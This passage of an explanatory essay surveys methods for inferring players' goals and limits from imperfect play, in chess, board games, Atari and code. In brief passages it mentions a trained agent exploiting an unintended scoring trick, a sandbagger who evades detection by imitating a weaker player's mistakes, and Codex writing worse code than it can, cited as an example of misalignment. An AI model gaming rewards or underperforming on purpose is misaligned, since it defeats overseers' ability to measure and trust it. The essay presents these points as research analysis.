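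Rawat and Rust describe a study that used the same reversal in professional tennis. Because the researchers could assume that servers want to win the game, they could estimate what servers believed about how serve direction affects their chances. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) mentions similar work in which researchers observed people doing tasks with known rewards and estimated how reliably those people chose well. An error model measured this way can help with tasks where the reward is unknown, provided people make the same kinds of mistakes in both sets of tasks.

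Moves alone can't separate a player's goal from the player's competence, but an observer who starts with knowledge or an assumption about one can use the moves to learn about the other. Suppose someone watching chess games knows how the pieces move and when a game ends, but not which side has won. If they assume that players choose what they prefer more often than not, they can work out the objective without being told it, because players steer towards trapping the enemy king and away from having their own king trapped. If they know the objective but don't make that assumption, they can learn from the same games that players are better than chance at pursuing it.

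## Does modelling a player's limits make the goal recoverable?

Nobody knows exactly how a real player falls short, but a researcher can assume a general form for the limitation, such as looking only a few moves ahead, and let a program infer the details and the goal together. If θ stands for everything unknown about the player, including the reward function and the size of each limitation, Bayes' rule gives

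P(θ | moves) ∝ P(moves | θ) × P(θ)

P(θ) is how plausible each combination θ seemed beforehand, and P(moves | θ) is how likely a player with that combination would be to make the recorded moves. The assumed form of the limitation determines P(moves | θ), so a wrong assumption affects everything the program infers.

The usual assumption is Boltzmann rationality, the noisy-choice formula that fitted the player who keeps the queen 70 percent of the time. It treats errors as random slips, with worse errors being rarer. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023) object in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* that the formula ignores how hard it is to work out what an option is worth. In chess, a checkmate in one move and a forced checkmate in six are both certain wins. If the alternatives are equally bad in both cases, the formula gives a player the same chance of finding either,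 although real players find the first far more often.

*Human irrationality* gives an example where this leads to a wrong goal. A simulated person on a small grid can walk to a large reward or a smaller one nearby. The person plans only four steps ahead, too few to reach the large reward, and so heads for the small one. A program that assumes noisy choice infers that the small reward is worth nearly as much as the large one.

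More observations would make this worse. Suppose the rewards are worth 4 and 1, b is 1, and distance doesn't matter. A noisy chooser would pick the small reward with probability 1/(1 + e³), or about 5 percent of the time. If the short-sighted person picks it twenty times out of twenty, the program will assign a high probability that the small reward is worth more.

### Temptation and false beliefs

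Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, added two specific failings to the random slips. People can be wrong about the facts, and they can abandon their plans. The researchers modelled abandoned plans with hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its value. With k = 1 and d in days, $110 tomorrow counts as only $55, so a person would rather have $100 today. But $100 in 30 days counts as about $3.23 and $110 in 31 days as about $3.44, so the same person would rather wait the extra day.

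In an example from Evans and colleagues, Alice passes a doughnut shop on her way to a vegetarian café. Suppose the café is worth 10 to her and the doughnuts 6, and she starts five steps from the café and three from the shop. With k = 1, the café is discounted to 1.67 and the doughnuts to 1.5, so she sets out for the café. Two steps later the discounted values are 2.5 for the café and 3 for the doughnuts, so she goes into the shop. Evans and colleagues call Alice naive because she did not foresee her change of mind. Beth has similar preferences but foresees the change, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

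The program compares many possible agents, with different preferences, beliefs, discount rates and amounts of random error, and calculates which of them would probably have taken the observed routes. In one test, the agent went to a doughnut shop twice and to the café once, by Beth's longer route. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café. A version without hyperbolic discounting inferred a preference for doughnuts and could account for the café trip only as random error. The 0.59 depends on the researchers' prior assumptions, and it rises if they assume that large random errors are less likely.

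To compare these inferences with people's, Evans and colleagues showed 50 people the same three trips, and 27 of them (54 percent) thought the agent preferred the café. The researchers count this as agreement with the program, but it is hardly different from an even split.

The explanations people gave for single trips are better evidence. The researchers told 120 people that the agent knew the area and showed them earlier trips to the café. They rated temptation as the most plausible explanation for Alice's route, and avoiding temptation for Beth's. People without this background more often suggested a false belief, such as not knowing that a nearer doughnut shop was open, or a simple preference for one shop over another. The program's top three explanations for each route matched theirs.

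This shows that the program's inferences somewhat resemble people's, but not that either are correct. No real person had walked these routes, so there was no true preference to check the inferences against. Evans and colleagues list finding a standard other than human judgement as a priority.

### When errors carry information

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan avoided this problem by simulating people whose rewards they had chosen. They altered the standard equation for optimal planning in eight ways to represent failings such as short-sightedness, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control. They then measured how much probability a program assigned to the true reward, given the resulting behaviour.

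Some flawed behaviour was more informative than perfect behaviour when the program knew which failing the person had. In one grid, a perfect planner always detours around a hole to reach a reward of 4, whether a second reward is worth 1 or nothing. An observer therefore cannot learn the second reward's value from the route. A person who plans only five steps ahead goes to the second reward if it is worth anything, so an observer who knows about this limit can tell the two cases apart.

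The same effect appeared in a driving simulation with four possible rewards, which differed in how much the driver cared about speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars whatever their preference, so the program gave the true reward a probability of about 25 percent, no better than guessing. Drivers who planned three steps ahead merged if they cared little about speed and overtook by leaving the road if they cared a lot, and the probability rose to about 50 percent.

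Random mistakes can also be informative. If a player always keeps the queen, we learn only that keeping it is better, but if they keep it 70 percent of the time and we know b, we also learn how much better.

When the program wrongly assumed noisy choice, it could do worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial guess. But its assumptions did not have to be exact. In many cases, knowing the type of failing but not its strength was enough to do better than assuming noisy choice. For short-sighted people, even the wrong model of short-sightedness did better than noisy choice.

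These results are a reason to look for the right type of limitation before measuring its size. For board games, a natural candidate is how far ahead a player searches.

### Inferring how much a player searches

Jacob and colleagues treat the amount of search as an unknown to infer from the moves. (Athul Paul Jacob also led the earlier work on keeping search close to a human policy.) Their model assumes that players choose moves by a known search method but stop after different numbers of steps. If β is the number of steps and R the reward function, the probability that a player from group i chooses action a in situation s is

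P(a | s) = Σ p(β | i) × π(a | s; R, β)

where the sum runs over all budgets β, and p(β | i) is how often players in that group use each one. Trying every budget separately would be slow, but a search of 100 steps passes through every shorter search on the way. One run therefore gives the predictions for all budgets up to 100.

The researchers first tested this on simulated agents in a maze with five exits of different value. The agents looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead, and the program had to infer both how far each agent looked and how much each exit was worth. It recovered the look-ahead distances almost perfectly and predicted 44 percent of the agents' moves. A noisy-choice model predicted 20 percent and showed no significant difference between the agents.

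Jacob and colleagues suggest that the remaining prediction errors came entirely from mistakes about what the exits were worth. Some errors must also have come from chance, because the agents chose their moves partly at random. But if the explanation is mostly right, the program learned the agents' limits better than their goals in a test where its assumptions about how they planned were exactly true.

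In the chess experiment, Jacob and colleagues assumed, rather than inferred, that all players had the goal of winning and differed only in how much they searched. They trained a network on about 6 million moves from human games to predict the next move and estimate the value of a position. They then kept this network unchanged and used another 75,000 moves, labelled with ratings and time limits, to infer how many positions each group of players examined in its search.

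The inferred budget rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed. Jacob and colleagues expected players to think harder against strong opponents, but chess sites usually pair players of similar strength, so the first two trends may largely be the same one. The effect of time is more independent evidence that the budget reflects thinking. Adding a budget improved predictions only slightly, from 42.1 percent of moves matched by the network alone to 43.6 percent with one fixed budget for everyone and 44.2 percent with budgets inferred for each rating group.

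The design also allows only a smaller search budget to explain weak play, because every group uses the same estimates of how good a position is. If a weak player searches as much as a strong one but misjudges the positions at the end of the search, the model can represent this only as a smaller budget. Distinguishing limited search from poor judgement requires a model in which both can vary.

### What improves with practice

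*Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) builds such a model for a simpler game, in which two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board and the first to get four in a row wins. The model scores a position using a weighted count of patterns, such as three pieces in a line with a gap, and searches ahead along the most promising moves. It also includes random noise and sometimes leaves out a pattern to represent a lapse of attention.

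The researchers fitted the weights, the rate of oversights and the amount of search to each person's games. The model then predicted about 41 percent of the moves left out of the fitting. *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning* describes using neural networks to estimate the noise ceiling for this game, which is roughly the best score any model could reach.

Van Opheusden and colleagues also tracked the eye movements of ten players, because a model can match people's moves without searching the way they do. The squares the players looked at resembled those the model visited in its search, with an average correlation of 0.54, which is evidence about how the players reached their decisions.

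In another experiment, 30 people played over five sessions and gained about 90 Elo points on average. According to the model, deeper planning accounted for 36 of these points and fewer oversights for 46. The players' weights got slightly worse, which lowered their ratings by about 7 points. Among 1,000 users of a mobile app, planning depth, attention and weights all improved with experience. The app users had started with worse weights than the laboratory participants, so they had more room to improve.

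When the researchers allowed 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move, people planned further ahead with more time but played no better. According to the model, they also overlooked more patterns at the longest limit, which cancelled out the benefit of planning further ahead. A single measure of a player's limits would have hidden both changes.

The pattern weights reflect a player's aims more closely than a search budget does. A player who gives a high weight to three in a row will try to build such lines, which is a plan in the sense used here. But the researchers measured the quality of the weights by how well the resulting scores agreed with each position's objective value. A taste for making threats would therefore count as poor judgement, as a love of wild attacks would in chess.

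### Removing the goal from the model

All these models assume that players pursue the goal in the rules. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, which *Nature* published in July 2026, tested what happens without that assumption. Collins, Zhang and colleagues had 302 people play games that were almost all new to them, mostly variations on getting several pieces in a row. Their "Intuitive Gamer" model looks only one move ahead and gives each move the score

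V = 2^n₁ + 2^n₂ + 2^(1 − ξ)

Here n₁ is the length of the line that the move makes, plus 1 if it wins the game, and n₂ is the length of the line that it stops the opponent from making, minus 0.5 unless it prevents a win. The distance from the centre of the board, ξ, runs from 0 to 1. If four in a row wins, completing a line of four contributes 2⁵ = 32 points, blocking the opponent's fourth piece contributes 16, and making a line of three contributes 8. The model chooses moves by the noisy-choice formula, so higher-scoring moves are more likely.

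This model predicted first-time players' moves better than both random choice and a version that searched about five moves ahead. It accounted for more than half of the moves made by 243 of the 302 players. Van Opheusden and colleagues had estimated that people with more experience of one such game planned four to six moves ahead, though only loosely after the first few. So novices are limited in a different way from practised players, and a model designed for one group may lead to wrong inferences about the other.

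The researchers then removed the terms for making lines and blocking them, which are the parts of the score that represent the goal. Without these terms, the model was worse at predicting people's moves and the forecasts they made, before playing, of which side would do better. The full model explained 81 percent of the variation in these forecasts, while a model that simulated random players explained 47 percent.

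Players could also offer a draw, and their opponents accepted 83 of 142 offers. In the preprint of *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, different versions of the model predicted these decisions from the game's likely result, its remaining length and how fun it was. The full model gave the actual decision a typical probability of about 57 percent. A version that could block the opponent but not pursue its own win gave it 53 percent, the same as a version based on random moves. The difference is small and rests on few decisions, but it suggests people judged whether to continue partly by their own chances of winning.

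These tests show that players were pursuing the stated goal, because a model with that goal fits better than one without it. They don't show that the goal could have been found from the moves, because the researchers wrote it into the score and gave all three terms equal weight. In some of the games, completing a line loses instead of wins, and the model fitted these games less well. These games would be a good test of whether the goal can be recovered. Researchers could hide the rule from a program, let the weight on making lines be positive or negative, and check whether the program can infer from the moves which rule the players were following.

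### Choosing a move the player can follow up

A model of a player's limits can be useful even when it assumes the goal rather than inferring it. In *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026) asked which single move would most help a chess player who must then continue alone. It may not be the move a strong engine recommends. Suppose the engine's move wins only if the player then finds four precise moves, and loses otherwise. A player who finds each one 70 percent of the time will win about 24 percent of the time. A simpler move that gives players of that level a 60 percent chance of winning is better for this player, even though the engine ranks it lower.

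Narayanan and colleagues trained a version of Leela on 256 million positions from human games, with ratings from 400 to 2800 as an input. For any position and rating, it predicts the player's next move and the expected result if people of that strength play on. If V(s) is the expected result in position s when the player chooses for themselves, and Q(s, a) is the expected result if they first play move a, the benefit of recommending that move is

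Δ(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

The program recommends the move with the highest Q. If it can step in only once in a game, the best strategy is provably to do so where Δ is largest, provided the estimates are right. With several interventions, this strategy is only an approximation, because Q is estimated as if the player will get no further help.

The researchers first tested this in simulated games from 100,000 positions at each of five ratings. The recommended moves did better than Stockfish's at every level, by over 2 percentage points for players rated 800 but only about 0.3 points for those rated 2400. When the program could intervene repeatedly, it kept its advantage over Stockfish until it chose about half the moves for 800-rated players, but only about 5 percent for 2400-rated players. Beyond those shares, the program chose so many of the moves that it was more accurate to assume strong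 play would follow.

The simulations favoured the method, because the same model chose the moves and played out the games. Narayanan and colleagues therefore recruited 20 players for 600 games. Each game began just after a move chosen by the human model, by Stockfish or by the new method, and the participant played on against the human model. To make differences visible in so few games, they used only positions where they expected their method to beat both alternatives by at least 20 percentage points.

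For players rated below 2000, the new method did significantly better than both alternatives. Its lead over Stockfish was more than 35 points among the weakest players. Among the strongest, it performed no differently from Stockfish, despite a predicted gap of 20 points. The leads are much larger than the benefit expected in ordinary games, which is a point or two, but they show that the model had correctly identified positions in which weaker players would fail to follow up an engine's move.

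This is closer to correction than an engine's advice is, because it accounts for what the player can do next. But the program's only inputs are the player's rating and the current position, so, like a vote among players of that rating, it may replace the player's plan instead of improving it. The game scores used in training also determine which results it treats as better.

### What the researchers had to supply

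In the chess and board-game studies, the researchers supplied the goal and used the moves to learn about the players' limits. Evans and colleagues did try to infer goals, but they specified the possible failings and limited the goals to a few places to eat. In the maze experiment, the researchers likewise supplied the agents' planning method and a list of five exits as the possible goals. Modelling the limits made the goal easier to recover in these two studies because the researchers had already ruled out most of the combinations of goals and limits that the impossibility theorem allows.

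Learning a player's limits from data still requires assumptions or information beyond the player's behaviour. The method in the 2019 study of learning biases instead of assuming them relied on people planning in the same way across similar tasks. It also needed either some tasks with known rewards, from which a network could learn how people plan, or a starting assumption that people are close to optimal, which gave a rough model of their planning.

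A model with a search budget can still help show whether a player was trying to win, which the noisy-choice formula can't do by itself because b, unlike a budget, can be negative. A player who wants to win but searches very little will miss distant threats but rarely overlook a free queen or a checkmate in one. If someone often misses such easy moves while handling harder problems well, no budget fits the pattern, and a researcher has reason to doubt that the person was trying to win.

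A careful sandbagger can avoid this by making only the mistakes a weaker player would make. The model would then infer a small budget and an honest wish to win, and predict the moves accurately.

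## Do the differences between weak and strong players reveal what they want?

A single player's moves don't settle what that player wants, even with a good model of their limits. Records of many players also show how play changes with skill. If novices and experts both want to win, the moves that become more common with skill should help them win, and those that disappear should be mistakes.

An invented example shows how this might work. In some position, 20 percent of novices and 60 percent of experts find the best move, while 50 percent of novices and 10 percent of experts fall into a trap. We can score each move a by the logarithm of the ratio between the two groups:

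score(a) = ln( P(a | expert) / P(a | novice) )

The best move scores ln(0.6/0.2), or about +1.10, and the trap scores ln(0.1/0.5), or about −1.61. The novices' games alone would suggest that they wanted to walk into the trap.

Comparing weak and strong players can help even when nobody in the records plays well. Suppose the strongest players available find the best move 30 percent of the time and fall into the trap 40 percent of the time, while weaker players find the best move 20 percent of the time and fall into the trap 50 percent of the time. A majority vote among the strongest players would choose the trap. But the best move's score is ln(0.3/0.2), or +0.41, and the trap's is ln(0.4/0.5), or −0.22, so the trend still favors the better move.

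The noisy-choice formula gives some reason to trust these scores. If two groups value the moves alike and differ only in their reliability, b, then a move's score is its value multiplied by the difference in b, plus a constant, so ranking the moves by score also ranks them by value.

Real groups differ in other ways too. Suppose 10 percent of novices and 30 percent of experts play an opening that is fashionable among strong players but no better than its rivals. That opening scores ln 3, or +1.10, the same as the best move in the example. Goals may also vary with skill, because people who care more about winning probably practise more. Someone who didn't know which group was stronger might also compare them the wrong way round, which would reverse the sign of every score.

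### Learning a reward from ranked games

Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, introduced T-REX, a method that learns a reward function from recordings ranked from worst to best. A neural network gives each moment of play a number, and the total over a recording is its predicted return R. If recording j ranks above recording i, training raises the probability

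P(j above i) = exp(R_j) / (exp(R_i) + exp(R_j))

This probability is 0.5 when the two returns are equal and about 0.88 when R_j is larger by 2. A reward of zero everywhere, which makes any behaviour look optimal, fails here because it can't rank any pair. The learned reward can also keep rising beyond the best recording, so an agent trained to maximise it may outplay every recorded player.

The researchers tested T-REX on eight Atari games. For each game, they took 12 recordings from different stages of a program's training, ranked them by true score, and hid the score display from the reward network. Agents trained on the learned reward beat the best recording in seven games and more than doubled its score in four. In Breakout, the best recording scored 32 and T-REX scored 221. The reported scores come from the best of three training runs. With recordings of human novices, again ranked by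 true score, T-REX beat the best recording in three of five games.

A high score doesn't prove that the method found the goal. In Q\*bert, the agent scored 32,346 against 800 for the best recording, although the learned reward predicted the true scores of better games poorly. The agent had found a trick, absent from the recordings, for repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge. In Pong, the learned reward was higher for long games with close scores. In Hero, the agent scored zero, while the best recording had scored 13,235.

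*SPLASH!* (2025), which extends this line of work to long contests against an opponent, attributes such failures partly to how hard it is to compare different sections of a long task. Chess would have this problem, since a clip of a strong player's opening and a clip of a weak player's endgame have little in common. T-REX reduces the problem in most games by never comparing a clip from a better recording with a later clip from a worse one. This restriction also encourages rewards that grow as the game goes on, whether or not the player is doing well.

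Someone still has to rank a subset of the recordings. In *TROFI* (2025), a network learns the reward from the ranked subset and then assigns rewards to the rest.

### Making a ranking out of noise

*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) presents D-REX, which needs no ranking from people. D-REX first clones the demonstrator, the person or program whose behaviour was recorded, then makes the clone worse by replacing a share of its actions with random ones. For Atari games, the researchers used five noise levels, from 2 to 100 percent, and recorded 20 games at each. T-REX then learned from these games, which were ranked from least noise (best) to most (worst).

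The resulting agents beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks, failing only at Pong. To check that the reward was more than a bonus for staying alive, the researchers also trained agents that received +1 for every step they survived. D-REX outperformed these agents in every game except Pong.

The researchers also prove that a learned reward will produce an agent better than the demonstrator whenever

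J\* − J_D > d + 2e/(1 − γ)

J\* is the best possible return and J_D is the demonstrator's return. The number d measures how far the agent's behaviour is from optimal, e is the largest error in the learned reward, and γ is the discount on later rewards. With γ = 0.99, the last term is 200 times e, so small errors in the reward matter a great deal. The condition is easier to meet when the demonstrator is weak, because there is more room for improvement.

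D-REX assumes only that the demonstrator does better than chance at whatever they are trying to do. But a random player makes different mistakes from a weaker human. If the position in the invented example has 30 legal moves, a random player chooses each with probability 1/30. Measured against random play, the trap that novices fall for scores ln 15, or +2.71, while the best move scores only ln 6, or +1.79. Adding noise can show that scattered slips are bad, but it makes a systematic error look like a skill. D-REX learns from long stretches of play, so good choices elsewhere might outweigh one trap.

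### Watching one player improve

Jacq, Geist and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from a Learner*, imagine Bob watching Alice learn a board game from her grandfather. Bob doesn't know the rules and can't understand what the others say. The researchers ask whether he could work out the goal of the game from how Alice improves, and then play better than both Alice and her grandfather.

Their method assumes that Alice improves in a particular way. She works out how well each action would turn out if she otherwise kept playing by her old policy, π₁. Her new policy, π₂, then makes each action's probability proportional to exp(value/α), where α controls how random she remains. Under this assumption, a reward that explains the change is

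r(s, a) = α ln π₂(a | s) + αγ E[D(π₁ ‖ π₂)]

The first term is larger for actions that Alice now prefers. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence D between her old and new policies, averaged over the situations that might come next. The true reward may differ from r by a term that moves points from one situation to another, but both rewards have the same best policy.

The old policy affects only the second term, so this differs from the log ratio in the invented example. If the game ended with Alice's move, the reward would depend only on her new policy. If she still chose the trap more often than the best move, the method would infer that she wanted the trap, even if she chose it less often than before. Its model of learning doesn't allow for a player who has improved but still misjudges the position.

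The method worked very well when the learner improved exactly as the model assumed. In a small grid world, the researchers gave it two successive policies that scored −19.7 and 0.72. An agent trained on the recovered reward scored 5.68, the highest score possible. The researchers then gave the method only recorded actions from four kinds of learner, three of which didn't improve in the assumed way. The observer outperformed three of the four learners and did slightly worse than the other.

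In tests on simulated robots, Jacq and colleagues scaled the scores so that the learner's first observed performance was 0 and its last was 1. The observer scored between 1.40 and 1.54 on three robots, but −0.99 on a hopping robot. The researchers suggest that the hopping robot fell over so often early in training that the method assigned reward to lying on the ground.

Later methods need different information about the learner. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020) uses the learner's behaviour and the successive parameters of its policy. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) uses behaviour alone but assumes the observer knows the learning rate, which nobody knows for a chess player.

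Even an ideal observer may learn little beyond the best action. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies learners whose average shortfall from the best choice shrinks towards zero. An observer who assumes that the learner's latest action is the best one can do almost as well as the learner, but can't always tell how much worse the other actions are. For example, a chess player who always opens with the king's pawn has no shortfall, whether that is the only good opening or all openings are equally good.

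The observer can recover the whole reward if the learner gradually settles into making noisy choices, with a known noise parameter b. To do so, the observer takes the logarithm of how often the learner chose each action, which is essentially the calculation that Rawat and Rust call trivial. This works here only because the researchers assume that the learner's estimates become correct. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that their noisy-choice model doesn't capture people's limited reasoning.

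### What a weaker player adds to a perfect one

Weaker players can show how much a mistake costs. Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, consider an observer who sees a perfect expert and some weaker players, and who knows the most that each weaker player can fall short by. Suppose the expert chooses A, a weaker player chooses B, and the weaker player falls short by at most 0.1. If nothing else depends on the choice, then

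0 ≤ r(A) − r(B) ≤ 0.1

An expert's choice of A over B shows only that A is at least as good as B. A weaker player's choice of B limits how much better A can be, which rules out every reward under which B is a disaster. This limit is useful only where the players behave differently and the weaker player's shortfall is small. Finding it also takes more data, especially when weaker players rarely choose some of their actions.

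Inverse reinforcement learning often assumes an optimal demonstrator, but no human plays chess perfectly. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, drop this assumption. Their observer has an upper limit on how far each player falls short of perfect play, and keeps only the rewards under which no player exceeds their limit. Adding a player can only shrink this set or leave it unchanged. The remaining rewards come close to agreeing with perfect play if some mixture of the players is nearly perfect, or if the players' behaviour is varied enough to rule out the wrong rewards.

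Kim and colleagues also construct cases in which a ranking method like T-REX keeps a fixed error while the error of their own method becomes arbitrarily small. They point out that their method, unlike ranking, can use two equally good players who specialise in different things.

Both methods set upper limits on how badly a player did. These limits alone can't rule out a reward that is the same for everything, because every player is perfect under it. Kim and colleagues need further conditions to exclude this reward. T-REX excludes it automatically because it ranks some recordings above others.

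### Estimating skill without ratings

ILEED, from Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, is told only who made each move. It assumes that all players share one optimal policy π\* and depart from it by choosing at random. If player i has expertise ρ_i and there are n legal moves, then

π_i(a | s) = ρ_i π\*(a | s) + (1 − ρ_i)/n

Training finds the policy and the expertise levels that together make the recorded moves most probable. Expertise can vary with the situation, so the method can learn from one player's strength in openings and another's in endgames.

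The researchers tried this on Lichess endgames with only kings and pawns, played by people rated from 1000 to 2000. They divided the games into five groups by rating and estimated one expertise level for each. The estimates were 0.9207, 0.9274, 0.9298, 0.9328 and 0.9329, from the weakest group to the strongest.

The five numbers are in the correct order, which would happen by chance only once in 120 tries. But the two strongest groups are practically tied. The test also used ratings to form the groups, though it didn't reveal which group was stronger. Estimating the skill of individual players with no rating information would be harder.

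The formula measures how closely a player follows a shared policy, so it can give weak players a high score for making the same mistake. For example, ten players might each reach a position with ten legal moves many times. Eight of them walk into a trap 91 percent of the time, the other two find the best move 91 percent of the time, and each player spreads the remaining choices evenly over the other moves. The formula fits these choices best when the trap is treated as the optimal move, which gives the eight players an expertise of 0.9 and the two strong players an expertise of zero. The average loss is then 0.86, compared with 1.94 when the strong players' preferred move is treated as optimal.

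In chess, conformity and skill often go together because stronger players' choices vary less. This may be why ILEED put the five groups in the right order. The same method would underrate a strong player with an unusual style.

Expertise can also be ambiguous when errors really are random. Suppose a player has five legal moves and chooses one of them 60 percent of the time and each of the others 10 percent. This could be a perfect player whose optimal policy mixes the moves in those proportions. It could also be a player with expertise 0.5 whose optimal policy always chooses the favored move, but who follows that policy only half the time and otherwise picks among all five at random (0.5 + 0.5/5 = 0.6). Beliaev and colleagues prove that the optimal policy is unique under certain conditions, one of which is that the method is given the skills each situation requires.

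*Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) allows for systematic errors by replacing random choice with a second policy that all players share. Each player's record then mixes good and bad behaviour in an unknown proportion. A classifier learns to predict which player took each action, and the differences between players help separate the two kinds of behaviour. In simulated control tasks, this worked about as well as training on only the optimal demonstrations, even when just 5 to 15 percent of each demonstrator's behaviour was optimal.

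The records can't show which of the two policies is good, because a player who follows the first 80 percent of the time and the second 20 percent produces the same data whichever we call optimal. Pan and colleagues therefore ask an expert to judge at least one example. One judgment may be enough to choose between the policies, but it doesn't explain what makes the chosen policy good. If strong players also share a fashionable opening, the method may count that opening as part of optimal play.

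### Does the ranking already contain the goal?

Ratings come from wins and losses, so a method that learns from ratings gets information about the goal from outside the moves. The same is true of the MMR given to the StarCraft clones. If the players had the opposite goal and we ranked them by how often they lost, T-REX would learn the opposite reward from the same recordings.

This problem is even plainer in Poiani and colleagues' limits. By the Elo formula, a player rated 200 points below an opponent should score 0.26 less per game than an equally rated player would, and an observer could use this difference as the weaker player's shortfall. But the difference measures game results, so using it assumes that results are what the players care about.

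Brown and colleagues reply that even a ranking based on scores doesn't explain why some recordings are better than others, so the method still has to infer the reasons. This is a fair point, because a complete ranking of 12 recordings carries at most about 29 bits of information, far too little to describe what matters on the screen. The method can learn from the ranking which recordings are better, but it has to learn the rest from the recordings themselves.

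People can rank recordings without seeing the scores, but they need to know the goal. The researchers showed paid workers pairs of Atari recordings and a short description of the game. The workers' majority judgements were right for 63 to 88 percent of pairs, depending on the game, and T-REX still beat the best recording in five of the eight games.

Order of learning is a more promising substitute, because an observer can know which game came first without knowing who won. Brown and colleagues tested this on simulated robots by ranking later recordings above earlier ones. This mostly worked about as well as ranking by true score. But the learner was a program trained on the true reward, so the order of its recordings also depended on the goal. Jacq and colleagues also used learners trained on the true reward in their experiments.

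For people, ranking by practice time assumes that they get better at what they want to do. This is still an assumption about goals, but it leaves the goal open, so it could apply to Minecraft, where one player may practise building and another exploring. It could even help with a sandbagger who is learning to lose convincingly. Ranking the sandbagger's games by date might reveal a wish to lose, whereas ranking them by result would suggest a wish to win.

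Practice also changes things unrelated to the goal, sometimes for the worse. In the four-in-a-row experiment by van Opheusden and colleagues, people's judgement of positions got slightly worse even as their results improved. A method that treats every change as progress would count the worse judgement as something the players wanted. It would also wrongly count changes in fashion, such as those in Go openings, as progress.

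Comparing players who started at different times would help separate the effects of practice from those of fashion. If someone who took up Go in 2010 and someone who took it up in 2020 both change in the same way with practice, the change is less likely to be a passing fashion, although it could still be a habit that teachers pass on to every student.

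## What follows for learning human values from imperfect demonstrations?

The rules of chess state the players' goal, so anyone can check whether a method has found it. Researchers would like to learn people's values more generally from their behaviour, so that AI systems can act on them, but that problem lacks much of what makes chess convenient.

In a hypothetical example, a hundred people pass a man slumped on a city pavement. Seventy walk on, twenty-five slow down and look, and five stop to ask if he is all right. A model that clones their behavior would walk on with probability 0.7, or nearly always at a low sampling temperature. In chess, we could use an engine to check whether the majority had made a mistake, but we have no such engine here.

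| | Chess | The man on the pavement |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed goal | The rules state it | People disagree about what they owe a stranger |
| Score | Win, draw or loss | No single number covers his health, his privacy and the passer-by's own plans |
| Rating | Comes from results | Rating people for kindness requires a view of what kindness demands |
| Checkable mistakes | An engine can show that a move loses | A doctor can establish that he was ill, but not that walking on was wrong |

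The seventy people who walked on may have had different reasons. Some may have thought the man was asleep, a factual mistake that a doctor could correct. Others saw that he was ill but were late for work, and felt ashamed an hour later. They fell short of their own standards, provided that the shame reflects those standards better than walking on did. Still others believe that strangers have no claim on their time. They made no mistake by their own standards, though many would call them wrong.

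Whether the people who didn't stop were wrong therefore depends on who judges. If each person judges their own conduct, they did nothing wrong. If the most common behaviour sets the standard, the five who stopped were wrong, although a majority might well say that people ought to stop. If the man himself judges, the answer depends on whether he wants help or wants to be left alone. Choosing among these judges is a moral decision and one of the normative assumptions that, according to the impossibility theorem, we can't get from behaviour.

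Watching how people change with experience is less helpful for learning human values than for learning intentions in chess. A nurse with twenty years' experience is better than a student at recognising illness, but also more used to seeing it. If the nurse stops less often than the student, the reason could be good judgement or fatigue.

### Code that continues the mistakes before it

Programming is an intermediate case. The goal is usually clear and tests can check the result, but the code that language models learn from contains many mistakes. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) introduced Codex, an OpenAI model fine-tuned on public code from GitHub. The researchers gave it 158 short programming problems, each preceded by three solved examples. Either all three solutions were correct or all three contained a subtle bug, such as counting one step too far.

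Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples, and an instruction to write correct code even if the earlier code had bugs helped only a little. Larger models wrote more correct code overall, as *Inverse Scaling* (2023) points out, but the buggy examples lowered their performance more. On GitHub, buggy code probably tends to be followed by more buggy code, so a model that continues the bugs predicts its training data better. Karvonen's chess network may have played badly after 20 random moves for the same reason.

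"Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code" uses this result to illustrate a definition of misalignment. A model is misaligned if it produces B when the user would prefer A, even though it can produce A and can tell which one the user wants. Codex could write better code, because it did so after correct examples. The evidence that it could tell what the user wanted is weaker. The researchers assumed that a little training would teach it to recognise the instruction. They thought it unlikely that the buggy examples had merely confused Codex, because such bugs are common on GitHub.

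Later models reproduced programmers' bugs even when the code they were given did not contain them. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, took 546 real bugs from Java projects and gave seven models the code preceding each buggy line. The models wrote the buggy version about as often as the correct one, averaging 149 buggy lines and 151 correct ones. On average, 44 percent of the models' bugs were identical to the programmer's original mistake, and for GPT-4o the figure was 83 percent.

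Such exact matches could mean that the models had learned systematic errors. The models could also have memorised the old version of the file, a risk that Guo and colleagues mention, and be repeating one person's slip. The study compared the text of the lines instead of running the programs, so its results can't distinguish between these explanations.

Models also copy bugs when adapting existing code to a new program. *Coding in a Bubble?* (2026) examined 1,250 failures at this task and found that in nearly 60 percent the model had overlooked the bug and reproduced it. How much of this comes from flawed training data is less clear. He, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *Bridging Generation and Training*, reviewed 114 papers on the link between flaws in training data and flaws in generated code, and concluded that the field still needs controlled studies of the cause.

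### Strong students with weak supervisors

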